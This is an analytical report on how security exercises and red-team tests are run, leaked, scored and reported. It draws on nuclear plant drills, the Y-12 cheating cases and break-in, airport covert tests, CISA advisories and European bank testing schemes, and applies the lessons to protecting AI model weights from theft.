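In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and argued that they would create conflicts of interest that violate the 2005 law. Under that law, the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations, which supports Lyman's argument if watching a plant's exercise does not count as conducting one. But the law also lets the NRC decide how much protection against conflicts is necessary.

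Both sides can cite the NRC staff's finding that plants have improved over two decades, but that exercises still reveal weaknesses inspectors can't readily see in security plans and other documents. For example, inspectors watching exercises have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another. The finding strongly supports live exercises, which the commissioners are keeping. It doesn't show who should run them, because the staff compared exercises with documents, not one kind of exercise with another.

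The current cycle allows that second comparison, since each plant should have one exercise of each kind. If the plants' own exercises turned up far fewer weaknesses, that would support Lyman. But outright failures are too rare to be much use. The NRC judged two of 33 exercises ineffective in 2025. At that rate, 54 NRC exercises over three years would produce about three failures, and if the plants' own exercises produced only one, the difference could easily be chance. The NRC would have to count smaller weaknesses, by the same standard in both kinds of exercise, and publish the totals before it stops running its own exercises.

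### Guards who had seen the plans

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. It belongs to the Department of Energy, so the NRC does not regulate it. In a June 2003 test, its guards defeated all four mock attacks, although a computer simulation had predicted that they would lose two decisively.

After a site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards who took part in a test had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspector general called the results "tainted" and said nobody should rely on them. Both guards denied that watching the simulations had affected their actions.

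Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site relied mainly on simulations and used live tests to check them. This test was meant to supply realistic data for the site's security plan. If the manager had accepted the wrong score, the site might have decided that its simulation was too pessimistic and written a plan that overestimated its guards.

Wackenhut's government-services arm guarded the site. A senior executive there confirmed that the two guards, both supervisors, had seen the plans, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. The executive said they were standing in for two absent supervisors, who had reviewed the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. If so, more than two people on the guards' side knew the plans. The newspaper also reported that Wackenhut received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding"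 rating for a period that included the test.

The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s, under several contractors. They said managers had told guards which building the attackers would target, replaced weaker guards with stronger ones, and kept extra armed guards ready to join in. The investigators found the accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees whom witnesses named denied sharing secret information. Wackenhut had acknowledged using extra guards. It now took a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and started the exercise with those people in those places.

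The guard company also helped plan the tests it took. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement and do more to keep test plans from the guards.

A simple calculation shows why a leak matters even if the guards are good. Suppose a well-defended site wins 90% of honest exercises and a poorly defended one wins 30%. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely sees the site win. The chance that it is well defended rises from 50% to

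0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose the guards know the plan, and that guards who know it win 90% of the time at either kind of site. The win then tells the outsider nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. If the outsider only suspects a leak, and puts its probability at one half, a poorly defended site wins 60% of the time on average and the chance becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Suspicion of a leak has alone removed more than half of the evidence. An organisation that can't show it kept the plan secret therefore loses much of the evidence that an actual leak would destroy, even if nobody leaked anything.

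### The 2012 break-in and the test that followed it

Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*), got through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. No guard saw them until they had reached it. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and officials had considered it one of the better sites.

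The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) traced those good ratings back to the contractors' assessments of their own performance. The local federal office had based its quarterly reports on these self-assessments, and headquarters had based its ratings on the quarterly reports. All three would have appeared to agree, even though only the contractors had looked at the site.

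An outside assessment had also been favorable. In May 2012 a separate office of the department concluded that the site's systems were very likely to detect an intruder. It had examined only the alarm system, and its conclusion may well have been correct, because alarms did go off on the night of the break-in. But a test of the alarms alone could not have found the other problems. The guards responded slowly and poorly, a camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months, and guards assumed that the noise the intruders made came from maintenance workers.

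The department ordered a full inspection, which included a written test of the guards' knowledge. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The guard company, by then called WSI Oak Ridge, had already distributed it widely, with the answers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had sent the draft to the site's operating company to check the questions for accuracy, and that company had forwarded it to the guard company. Within about a day, a guard officer was describing it as revised study questions, and supervisors were passing it down the ranks.

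The guard company's staff said they had not intended to cheat. The inspector general doubted this but had no direct evidence against it. The inspectors rewrote the test, and the company later lost its contract at Y-12, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

The inspectors sent the draft to the contractors because federal officials at nuclear sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check such questions, so the people under test were best able to correct it. The inspector general saw this lack of knowledge, and the officials' limited involvement, as a cause of the leak. The agency in charge of Y-12 disagreed and blamed a contractor official who had abused a position of trust.

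An AI developer would face the same difficulty, because few outsiders understand its systems well enough to write a realistic attack. The testers could ask the developer's engineers to check facts about many parts of the system without revealing which parts the attack will involve. Or they could submit ten scenarios for review and use only two, without saying which. If the scenarios leaked and the defenders prepared for all ten, they would still get some useful training.

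### Announced drills and covert tests

Nuclear guards always know that an exercise is coming, but American airport screeners learn about a test only afterwards. Undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security carry mock weapons and explosives to checkpoints. ABC News reported in June 2015 that the investigators had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. If those attempts were typical, the screeners' true failure rate was very unlikely to be below 88%. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round. Both figures came from unnamed officials, since the government keeps the detailed results secret.

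| Test | What the defenders knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC exercises up to 1998 | An exercise was coming | 27 of 57 plants failed, by Lyman's count |
| NRC exercises in 2025 | An exercise was coming | 2 of 33 were ineffective |
| Y-12 in June 2003 | Two guards had seen all four scenarios | The guards won all four, after a simulation had predicted two losses |
| Airport checkpoints in 2015 | Nothing | Screeners missed 67 of 70 |

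Surprise alone does not explain the gap between airports and nuclear plants. A screener has to find a hidden object among thousands of ordinary bags, while a guard can hardly overlook a mock gunfight. Announced exercises can still be hard to pass, since nearly half of the plants failed in the 1990s, when they also had notice.

Unlike announced drills, which show what defenders can do when they are ready, covert tests show how they perform on an ordinary day. The Y-12 break-in happened on an ordinary night, and the guards were used to false alarms and unannounced repair crews. They would probably have been alert for an announced drill, and the broken camera might have been repaired beforehand.

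A developer can learn more by testing the same defence with and without warning. If guards stop a stranger at the machine hall in an announced drill but let one through in an unannounced drill a month later, they know what to do but either weren't paying attention or have grown used to seeing strangers there. If they fail both times, the developer should look first at training and equipment. A mock armed assault has to be announced, so a developer that relies on armed guards cannot realistically test how they would respond to one on an ordinary night. It can still run unannounced tests of how quickly someone checks an alarm.

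### The power to declare that a test does not count

European financial supervisors have a remedy that Y-12 lacked. A TIBER-EU test manager can declare a compromised test invalid, and the authority can then refuse to certify it.

Refusing the certificate gives a bank's managers a selfish reason to keep the test secret. A bank that leaks its test loses the certificate it needed and may have to repeat a process that can last more than a year. At Y-12, by contrast, a leak could improve the guard company's score while leaving the government with a false picture of its own defences. The refusal works only if the test manager finds out about the leak, so the manager's direct contact with the testers matters here too.

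The power could also tempt a firm that is doing badly to spoil its own test and erase an embarrassing result. To prevent this, the authority should keep whatever the testers found before the leak, make the firm fix it, and order a new test.

The NRC has had a weaker version of this power. Its inspectors could call an exercise "indeterminate" if something skewed the result so badly that they couldn't tell who had won. According to Nuclear News, the NRC is dropping that label along with others, a few years before plants take over the exercises. Inspectors can still record problems, but they will no longer have a formal way to mark a result as unusable.

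None of the AI laws described earlier gives an outsider this power, but a developer could grant a similar power by contract. The developer would name an outside body, such as an auditor or a government institute, and publicly promise not to cite any test that the body refused to certify. It could announce this as a standing arrangement to avoid warning the defenders about a particular test.

### When a developer picks, pays and briefs its own testers

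Suppose a developer chooses a testing company, pays it and tells it what to attack. Nobody has to cheat for the result to come out too favourable. The testers may hope for another contract next year, and the developer may sincerely think that the attack it fears least is unrealistic. AI developers do not appear to have published evidence about how they guard against this. An outsider would want to see at least the following:

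- **Who chose the attack.** The split that the NRC has approved for the current cycle is a reasonable minimum. An outsider selects the targets and lines of attack, the developer fills in the details, and the outsider approves the result. The developer should also keep a record of every change it requested, since a series of requests that all made the attack easier would be revealing.
- **How the testers earned their fee.** The developer should agree the fee beforehand and pay it whatever the result. It should also disclose any other work the testers do for it. If an outside body decides who carries out the next test, the testers have less reason to please the developer.
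- **Who knew, and when.** The list should include lawyers, schedulers and anyone else who handled the dates or the plan. At Y-12 the written test spread through people who had no need to see it. A separate mark on each copy would help the developer trace a leak.
- **Whether the defenders were the usual ones.** The outside body can pick a moment without warning and have the developer record who is on duty and which equipment is broken. The developer then has to explain any differences on the day of the test.
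- **What people expected.** Someone outside the security team should write down a prediction before the test. The leak in 2003 came to light because the guards did much better than the simulation had predicted.
- **Where the report went.** The testers should be able to send their full report to the outside body, and to tell it about any pressure, without asking the developer first.

Most of this costs little compared with a 12-week attack. The first item is the hardest, because it requires an outsider who understands the developer's systems well enough to choose a serious attack. Y-12 shows how easily that job can pass back to the people being tested.

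A developer that can't provide this evidence may still learn a lot from its own tests. Outsiders should believe it if it reports that its hired testers reached the weights, because it has little reason to make that up. But if it reports that they failed, outsiders can't tell whether the defences were strong or the attack was weak.

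## Judging the results and getting weaknesses fixed

Even when outsiders trust a test, they can disagree about whether the defenders passed it. In August 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks, published an account of two red-team assessments it had run at the same time. The testers used nearly identical methods on a water utility and an organisation that provided government services, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Starks (2026) covered the results under the headline *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. But Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the testers took full control of both networks.

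*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the utility's defenders caught and isolated the first intrusion. The testers then switched to assumed access, and the defenders still intercepted part of what they did. At the other organisation the security team never flagged the intrusion, and Paganini says it learned of the attack only when CISA described it afterwards. The two organisations did equally badly if the score depends on whether the testers reached their objective, but the utility did much better if it depends on whether anyone noticed them. A developer should decide which to measure before a test.

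### Two ways to score

The NRC has sorted the results of its force-on-force exercises into four ratings. The first two columns of this table follow the NRC's definitions, and the third adapts them to the theft of model weights.

| Rating | Nuclear exercise | Possible equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site carried out its approved protective strategy effectively | The defenders stopped the testers before they could take anything useful |
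| Marginal | The guards prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers had already simulated destroying part of one | The testers could have taken the encrypted weights but not the key |
| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | The testers could have taken a complete, usable copy |
| Indeterminate | Something skewed the exercise so badly that inspectors could not determine the outcome | The defenders knew about the test, or its organisers made a serious mistake |

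Nuclear inspectors rate a site against its own plan. If the guards stop the attackers but use tactics that conflict with their training, inspectors can therefore call the result indeterminate. That seems fair, because a different shift might not improvise as well.

A marginal result should worry an AI developer more than a nuclear plant operator. If an attack disables one of a plant's two pumps, the operator can repair it before the next attack. But someone who takes an encrypted copy of the weights can keep it for years while waiting for a chance to get the key.

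Under the April 2026 decision described in the previous section, the NRC is replacing these labels with descriptions of weaknesses to correct. European financial supervisors never used such labels. The ECB says a TIBER-EU test will not result in a "pass or fail", and calls such tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The testers' report lists the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and any leg-ups they received.

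Reporting the results without a verdict suits a test with leg-ups (help given to the testers), because a single verdict would treat a team that broke in unaided like one that received a login. Leaving out the verdict may also make staff more candid. But the largest banks still have something at stake, since the ECB has their ordinary supervisors assess the results and follow them up. Directors who receive a long list of findings without a verdict may also find it hard to tell whether to be alarmed.

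An AI developer could use both methods by rating each barrier separately and keeping the full record behind each rating. In the leased data centre example, the entrance and the final defences would get good ratings and the internal network a bad one. Someone would have to write down the rating criteria before the attack, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a breached barrier was never very important.

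### The 2025 nuclear results

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, which would normally include 36 exercises. Bad weather prevented two exercises and a lapse in government funding prevented one more. Of the 33 that took place, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 lists 38 exercises: 34 effective, four indeterminate and none ineffective. From 2024 to 2025, the share of effective exercises barely changed, from 89% to 91%, while the share of ineffective ones rose from zero to 6%. Whether the plants did better or worse in 2025 depends on how the four indeterminate results are interpreted. If all four were really defeats, 2024 was the worse year. Once the NRC drops the "indeterminate" label, outsiders will no longer know how many exercises fall into that group.

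Eight exercises were rated ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with never more than two in a year. All eight led to "Green" findings, the lowest of four grades, which the NRC defines as "very low" significance. A Green finding requires no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem. The colour rates the shortcoming behind a poor exercise rather than the exercise itself, but a member of the public who looked only at the colours would not learn that a plant had done badly in a mock attack.

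NRC inspectors recorded 61 findings at power plants in 2025. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of them, and force-on-force inspections, which stage mock attacks, produced five. The NRC completed 26 cybersecurity inspections, an average of about 1.6 findings each. It expects this number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature, since these inspections became part of its regular programme only in 2022.

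A finding usually means that a plant failed to meet a requirement, and the number of findings depends on how many requirements there are and how thoroughly inspectors check them. These figures therefore don't show that the plants' computers are eight times weaker than their guards, and it would be a mistake for an AI developer to set its security budget by counting findings.

The total number of findings, including those at fuel plants, fell from 123 in 2024 to 64 in 2025. The NRC also carried out fewer inspections, 162 instead of 180, but findings per inspection still fell by about 42%. Security may have improved, but in June 2025 the NRC also told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant was performing poorly, and examining fewer samples usually leads to fewer findings. Anyone who publishes a count of weaknesses should also publish the amount of testing.

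### What a few trials can prove

Two failures in 33 exercises is a failure rate of 6%, but 33 exercises are too few to estimate the plants' true failure rate precisely. If every exercise had the same chance of failure, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from roughly 0.7% (about one failure in 140 exercises) to 20% (one in five).

For a single site the uncertainty is much greater. Suppose a site wins both of its exercises. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of two wins is (1 − *p*)². The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which two wins would happen only 5% of the time:

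(1 − *p*)² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%.

A site that loses more than three exercises in four would still win two in a row about one time in 20. The same calculation gives the limit for any number of clean trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

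A site needs 59 trials without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate below 5%. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of passing 59 trials in a row would be about 4.8% (0.95^59), while the chance of passing 58 would be slightly above 5%. A nuclear plant would need nearly 90 years to complete 59 trials at two exercises every three years.

Even these limits are too generous, because the calculation depends on three assumptions that real exercises do not satisfy.

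It assumes that the trials are independent, but exercises in the same inspection share a site, a defensive plan and many of the same guards. In the extreme case, where every exercise at a site would end the same way, the NRC's 33 exercises would amount to only 18 separate trials. If the two failures happened at different sites, the interval would widen to between about 1% and 35%.

It also assumes the trials are alike. An average failure rate of 6% could mean that every plant loses 6% of the time, or that one plant in ten loses 60% of the time and the rest never lose. The public totals don't show which is true, although the second case would be much more useful to an attacker who knew which plant to choose.

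The weakest assumption is that the trials are representative of real attacks. Guards know that an exercise is coming, and the mock attackers stay within the design basis threat. A real attacker chooses the time, place and method, and will probably avoid those the defenders have handled well. A 6% failure rate in exercises therefore does not mean that a real attack would have a 6% chance of success. More exercises of the same kind would narrow the interval around the exercise failure rate without bringing it any closer to the failure rate in real attacks.

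All three problems are worse for model weights. A developer might run one covert test every three years, against defences that change every few months, with testers far less capable than a state attacker. Three scenarios in one test are not three independent trials, because the same analysts watch for all of them and become more suspicious after catching the first.

A developer can learn something from fewer than 59 attacks, because the calculation uses only the trial results and engineers often know more than that. A correctly configured login rule that refuses an expired account will refuse it again under the same conditions, so a few checks may be enough. A guard who stops a stranger on Monday, however, may be too tired or distracted to stop one on Thursday. Developers should therefore use most of their repeated trials to test people and procedures, whose behaviour varies.

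Small trials are also easy to repeat. A developer could measure every week how long someone takes to check a door alarm, varying the door and the hour, and reach 59 trials in little over a year. The result would cover only one part of the defence, and staff would come to expect the drills, but it would be a real measurement. A long covert attack is better for finding weaknesses nobody had thought of, and it is useful even if it provides no estimate of a failure rate.

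### Lessons from published red-team results

Few organisations let others read about their red team tests. CISA's advisories are an exception, because CISA writes them with the organisations it tested and leaves out their names.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes an assessment of about three months at an American critical infrastructure organisation. The testers first got in through something that an earlier third-party security test had left behind. They then took control of the organisation's main network and reached several sensitive business systems, but did not find a way to the network that held its industrial equipment.

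CISA draws three lessons. The organisation had too few technical controls and relied too heavily on security software installed on individual machines. Its staff needed more training, support and resources. Its security team had already found and reported a weakness that helped the testers get in, but the organisation's leaders gave it low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do.

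The leftover from the earlier test shows a risk of commissioning a red team. The ECB wants testers to remove hidden access and malicious software when they finish. It also wants plans for restoring backups made during a test, since those backups may contain the testers' tools and restoring them could bring the tools back months later. A developer should have someone other than the testers check that nothing remains.

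This assessment is also hard to score because an early warning helped the defenders and a later agreement helped the testers. The testers thought the first weakness so serious that they reported it at once, and the defenders detected much of the testers' activity on one part of the network only after that warning. The defenders then removed most of the testers' access over several weeks. Eventually the testers and their contacts at the organisation agreed that the defenders would only watch and report.

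In July 2024 CISA published four lessons from an assessment of a federal agency (CISA, 2024). The agency's controls were too weak, it did not collect and analyse its logs well, and it looked mainly for signs of attack that it already knew. The fourth lesson was that bureaucracy and scattered teams got in the defenders' way. Bennet's three lessons from the 2026 assessments also include breaking down internal silos and reducing administrative friction. This matters for model weights because an attack route that runs through a building, a network and a personnel office also crosses departments.

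The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The tests found mostly ordinary weaknesses. Some firms had unpatched systems, weak passwords, or accounts with more access than their owners needed. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving the network, which would be among the most serious of these weaknesses for an AI developer.

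The review reports 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, but not the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. The firms assessed their own use of threat intelligence and scored above target in every area. A firm can have good threat intelligence and weak defences, so these scores don't contradict the test results, but they are a reason not to accept a high self-assessment in place of a simulated attack.

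None of these organisations is an AI developer, and three of the four American ones had asked to be tested, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common any weakness is at AI companies. They are best used as a checklist. A developer can look for forgotten test tools, shared passwords and ignored internal warnings in a few days, before it pays a team to spend 12 weeks attacking it.

### From the last attack to a repair plan

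When a TIBER-EU attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what has been going on, and the closure phase begins. The ECB sets out the following steps.

| Step | Deadline | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's report | 4 weeks after the attack | What the testers tried, what worked, the causes of each success and suggested repairs |
| Blue team's report | 10 weeks after the attack | Which of the testers' actions the defenders detected, with log entries as evidence |
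| Replay | 10 weeks after the attack | Both teams go through the attack step by step |
| Purple teaming | 10 weeks after the attack | Both teams discuss or try out what the attack did not cover |
| Summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the test manager has assessed both reports | The weaknesses, their causes, the repairs, and who will make them by when |
| Attestation | After the authority approves the summary and plan | Confirmation that the test followed the rules |

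The two reports are most useful side by side, because defenders can't remember events they never saw. When they match their logs to the testers' list of actions, each gap must have an explanation. The system may have had no sensor covering it, the sensor may have raised an alarm that nobody read, or someone may have read the alarm and dismissed it, and each of these failures needs a different repair.

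During the replay, the testers also say what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is only their opinion, but they have just spent 12 weeks testing the defences, and it helps indicate how much more a state could achieve than a small hired team.

Purple teaming goes further, because the testers no longer have to hide. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests exploring attacks that are "extreme but plausible" and might occur in the near future. The teams can talk through a scenario or try it on real systems. The testers can repeat one step of the attack while the defenders adjust an alarm until it goes off. An AI developer could use the session to explore combinations that were too dangerous to try in secret, such as a guard and a system administrator both working for the attacker.

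The guidance warns that defenders may struggle to switch from fighting the testers to helping them, and it asks testers to acknowledge what the defenders did well. It also says that purple teaming does not replace the covert attack. Defenders who succeed with the testers beside them have learned how to detect that attack, but they have not shown that they would notice it when they weren't expecting it.

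If the defenders keep catching the testers in the last part of an attack, the test can switch to a variant called "catch-and-release". The defenders are told about the test and report each suspicious event to the testers, who confirm whether they caused it. If they did, the defenders unblock the machine or account so the attack can continue. This gives the developer several measurements of detection instead of one, though the analysts being measured know that a test is under way.

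Afterwards the firm writes a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the repair, its priority, the expected completion date and the people responsible. It also covers the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired and, where relevant, the risk of the repair. For example, a new lock on a machine hall might keep out thieves but delay firefighters.

The timetable is too slow for the worst findings. In the calendar from an earlier section, the attack ended on 21 November 2027. If the test manager took two weeks to assess the reports, the plan would be due on 9 April 2028, 20 weeks after the attack. A developer cannot leave a known route to its weights open that long. The ECB allows the control team to reveal a weakness during the test if the weakness puts the bank in imminent danger, while saying as little as possible about the test. The NRC expects a plant to provide temporary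 protection, where appropriate, while it works out a permanent repair. A developer could post an extra guard, suspend an account or take one copy of the weights offline on the day the testers report the problem, even if that spoils the rest of the scenario.

### Checking that the repair works

The ECB's closure phase does not include a retest. The authority attests to the test after approving the firm's repair plan, which may be long before the firm finishes the repairs, and the next test is normally three years away.

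The attestation also covers less than its name may suggest. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers did not attack, and whether the firm used internal testers. It need not list the flags the testers reached. A bank could therefore hold a valid attestation even if the testers reached every flag and the bank has not yet fixed anything. If AI developers adopted a similar certificate, they should not advertise it as proof of good security.

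The Bank of England says a firm should check that its repairs work in practice and reduce its exposure, and it recommends oversight by risk managers and internal auditors. It also warns that a quick repair often leaves the underlying problem in place.

Suppose testers enter an AI developer's office with a badge that belonged to a contractor who left in March. The developer can cancel the badge in a minute, and a retest will show that it no longer works. But nobody tells the badge office when a contract ends, so by next month another former contractor's badge will still be active. A better repair is to connect the contract records to the badge system. The developer can check this repair by comparing all active badges with the list of current staff and contractors. This covers every badge, so it avoids the problem of small samples.

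Fixes that depend on how staff behave need repeated, unannounced tests. If testers got past a reception desk because the receptionist did not want to seem rude, one refusal a month later is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. A sensible plan would set the number of tests in advance and keep the finding open until the reception staff have passed them all.

The original testers are well placed to repeat their own attack, but a new team is more likely to find a way round the repair. British regulators strongly encourage firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests and will question a firm that has not. A developer could have the first team check that the repair stops the original attack, and have the next team look for ways round it.

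Some findings will stay open because the repair costs too much or would stop people from working. A named senior person should then accept the risk for a limited time. The organisation in CISA's November 2024 assessment made the wrong decision about a weakness it knew about. An expiry date would at least force leaders to review such a decision.

### The report as something worth stealing

A successful red team's report may be the most useful document in the company to a thief, and it is a small file that people want to email to each other. The ECB calls both teams' reports highly sensitive and says firms must control who can read them, how they circulate, how long they are kept and how they are destroyed.

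The ECB does not prescribe who may read the findings or how long to store them, and no AI developer appears to have published its own rules on either.

| Material | Readers | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of both teams | Control team, the person responsible for all the repairs, and any outside body that certifies the test | An offline computer in a guarded room, with a record of every reading |
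| A single finding | The people who will repair it | A restricted system, without the steps before and after it |
| Summary for the board | Directors and the senior managers responsible | Numbered copies without system names or locations |
| Causes and lessons | Security staff across the company | Ordinary internal systems, once the repairs have passed their retests |

The full reports should have at least as much protection as the weights. If the developer keeps the reports on its ordinary office network, a thief who couldn't reach the weights directly might steal the reports first and use them to plan the theft. The same protection should cover drafts, meeting recordings, engineers' repair tickets and any internal AI assistant that can search company documents.

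Secrecy can make weaknesses harder to fix. An engineer who sees one finding without its context may repair the wrong thing, and the federal agency that CISA tested suffered because its teams were too separate. The person who reads all the reports together can supply the missing context. The replay also brings both teams into one room, so some defenders will inevitably learn the whole route.

A developer may still need the full reports after the repairs are complete. The next testers may use them to check that an old weakness has not returned, and a regulator or court may require the company to keep them. The developer could destroy all working copies after the retests and keep one copy offline. It should also record the destruction, including that of copies held by the testing company, because an unrecorded copy is the most likely to leak.

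### How the nuclear regulator publishes totals

US law requires the NRC to report the results of its security exercises to Congress every year in both classified and unclassified form. The public version gives the totals above. A separate, unpublished enclosure describes each finding in detail.

The NRC applies the same idea to individual plants. Its website shows whether a plant's security findings were Green or "greater than Green", but not which of the three higher grades they received or what was wrong. This lets the public see that a plant has a serious problem without showing a possible attacker what it is. British regulators used to share CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish common weaknesses without naming the firms.

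Reporting only totals protects nuclear plants because there are many of them. If two exercises out of 33 were ineffective, an attacker still does not know which plant to target. An AI developer may have only a handful of sites that hold its best model, and perhaps one full-spectrum test in three years, so reporting one test and one failure would show an attacker which site to target.

One solution is for a government institute or an industry body to combine several developers' results and publish annual figures, as the Bank of England does for 13 firms. Because there are only a few leading developers, readers might still guess which one had failed, especially if one suddenly closed an office for building work. Guessing would be harder if the figures covered several years and included cloud companies and data-centre operators.

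### What a developer could publish on its own

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a full-spectrum test. Much of the useful information would not help a thief, and a developer could release it once the urgent repairs have passed their retests:

- **What the test covered.** This includes the class of attacker, the disciplines, the length of the attack, the size of the team, and the attackers and methods that the test left out.
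- **How much help the testers had.** A reader needs to know whether they started outside the building or with an employee's login.
- **Who can vouch for it.** The developer can name the body that certified the test and attach its statement.
- **The result in broad terms.** One sentence could say whether the testers reached the weights or a substitute for them, and whether the defenders detected them first.
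- **The state of the repairs.** The developer can give the number of serious findings, how many have passed a retest, how many are overdue and the age of the oldest.

Any public account of the test should withhold the routes the testers used, the names of systems and suppliers, the location of the weights, and anything about a weakness that has not been fixed. It can state that guards arrived within the required time, but it should leave out the exact number of minutes, which would help someone plan a break-in.

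The state of the repairs may be the most informative item, because it doesn't depend on the testers' skill. A developer that repairs nine out of ten serious findings within a month is probably managing its security well, whatever the attack found. But a company can improve this figure by calling fewer findings serious, so the testers or the certifying body should assign the severity.

A developer could object that admitting a failure invites attacks. The objection has some merit, particularly if the cause takes years to remove, and delaying the admission by six or 12 months seems reasonable. But capable attackers already assume that leading AI companies have weaknesses, and they would learn little from a sentence about one that has been repaired.

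The greater danger is that developers publish only their successes. Suppose a company's defences fail half the time and it runs five independent tests. The chance that it has at least one good result to announce is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. A developer can avoid suspicion of selective publication by registering each test with an outside body before it starts and promising to publish an outcome for every one, including those it abandons. The register could stay confidential until the test is over, so the defenders would learn nothing about it in advance.
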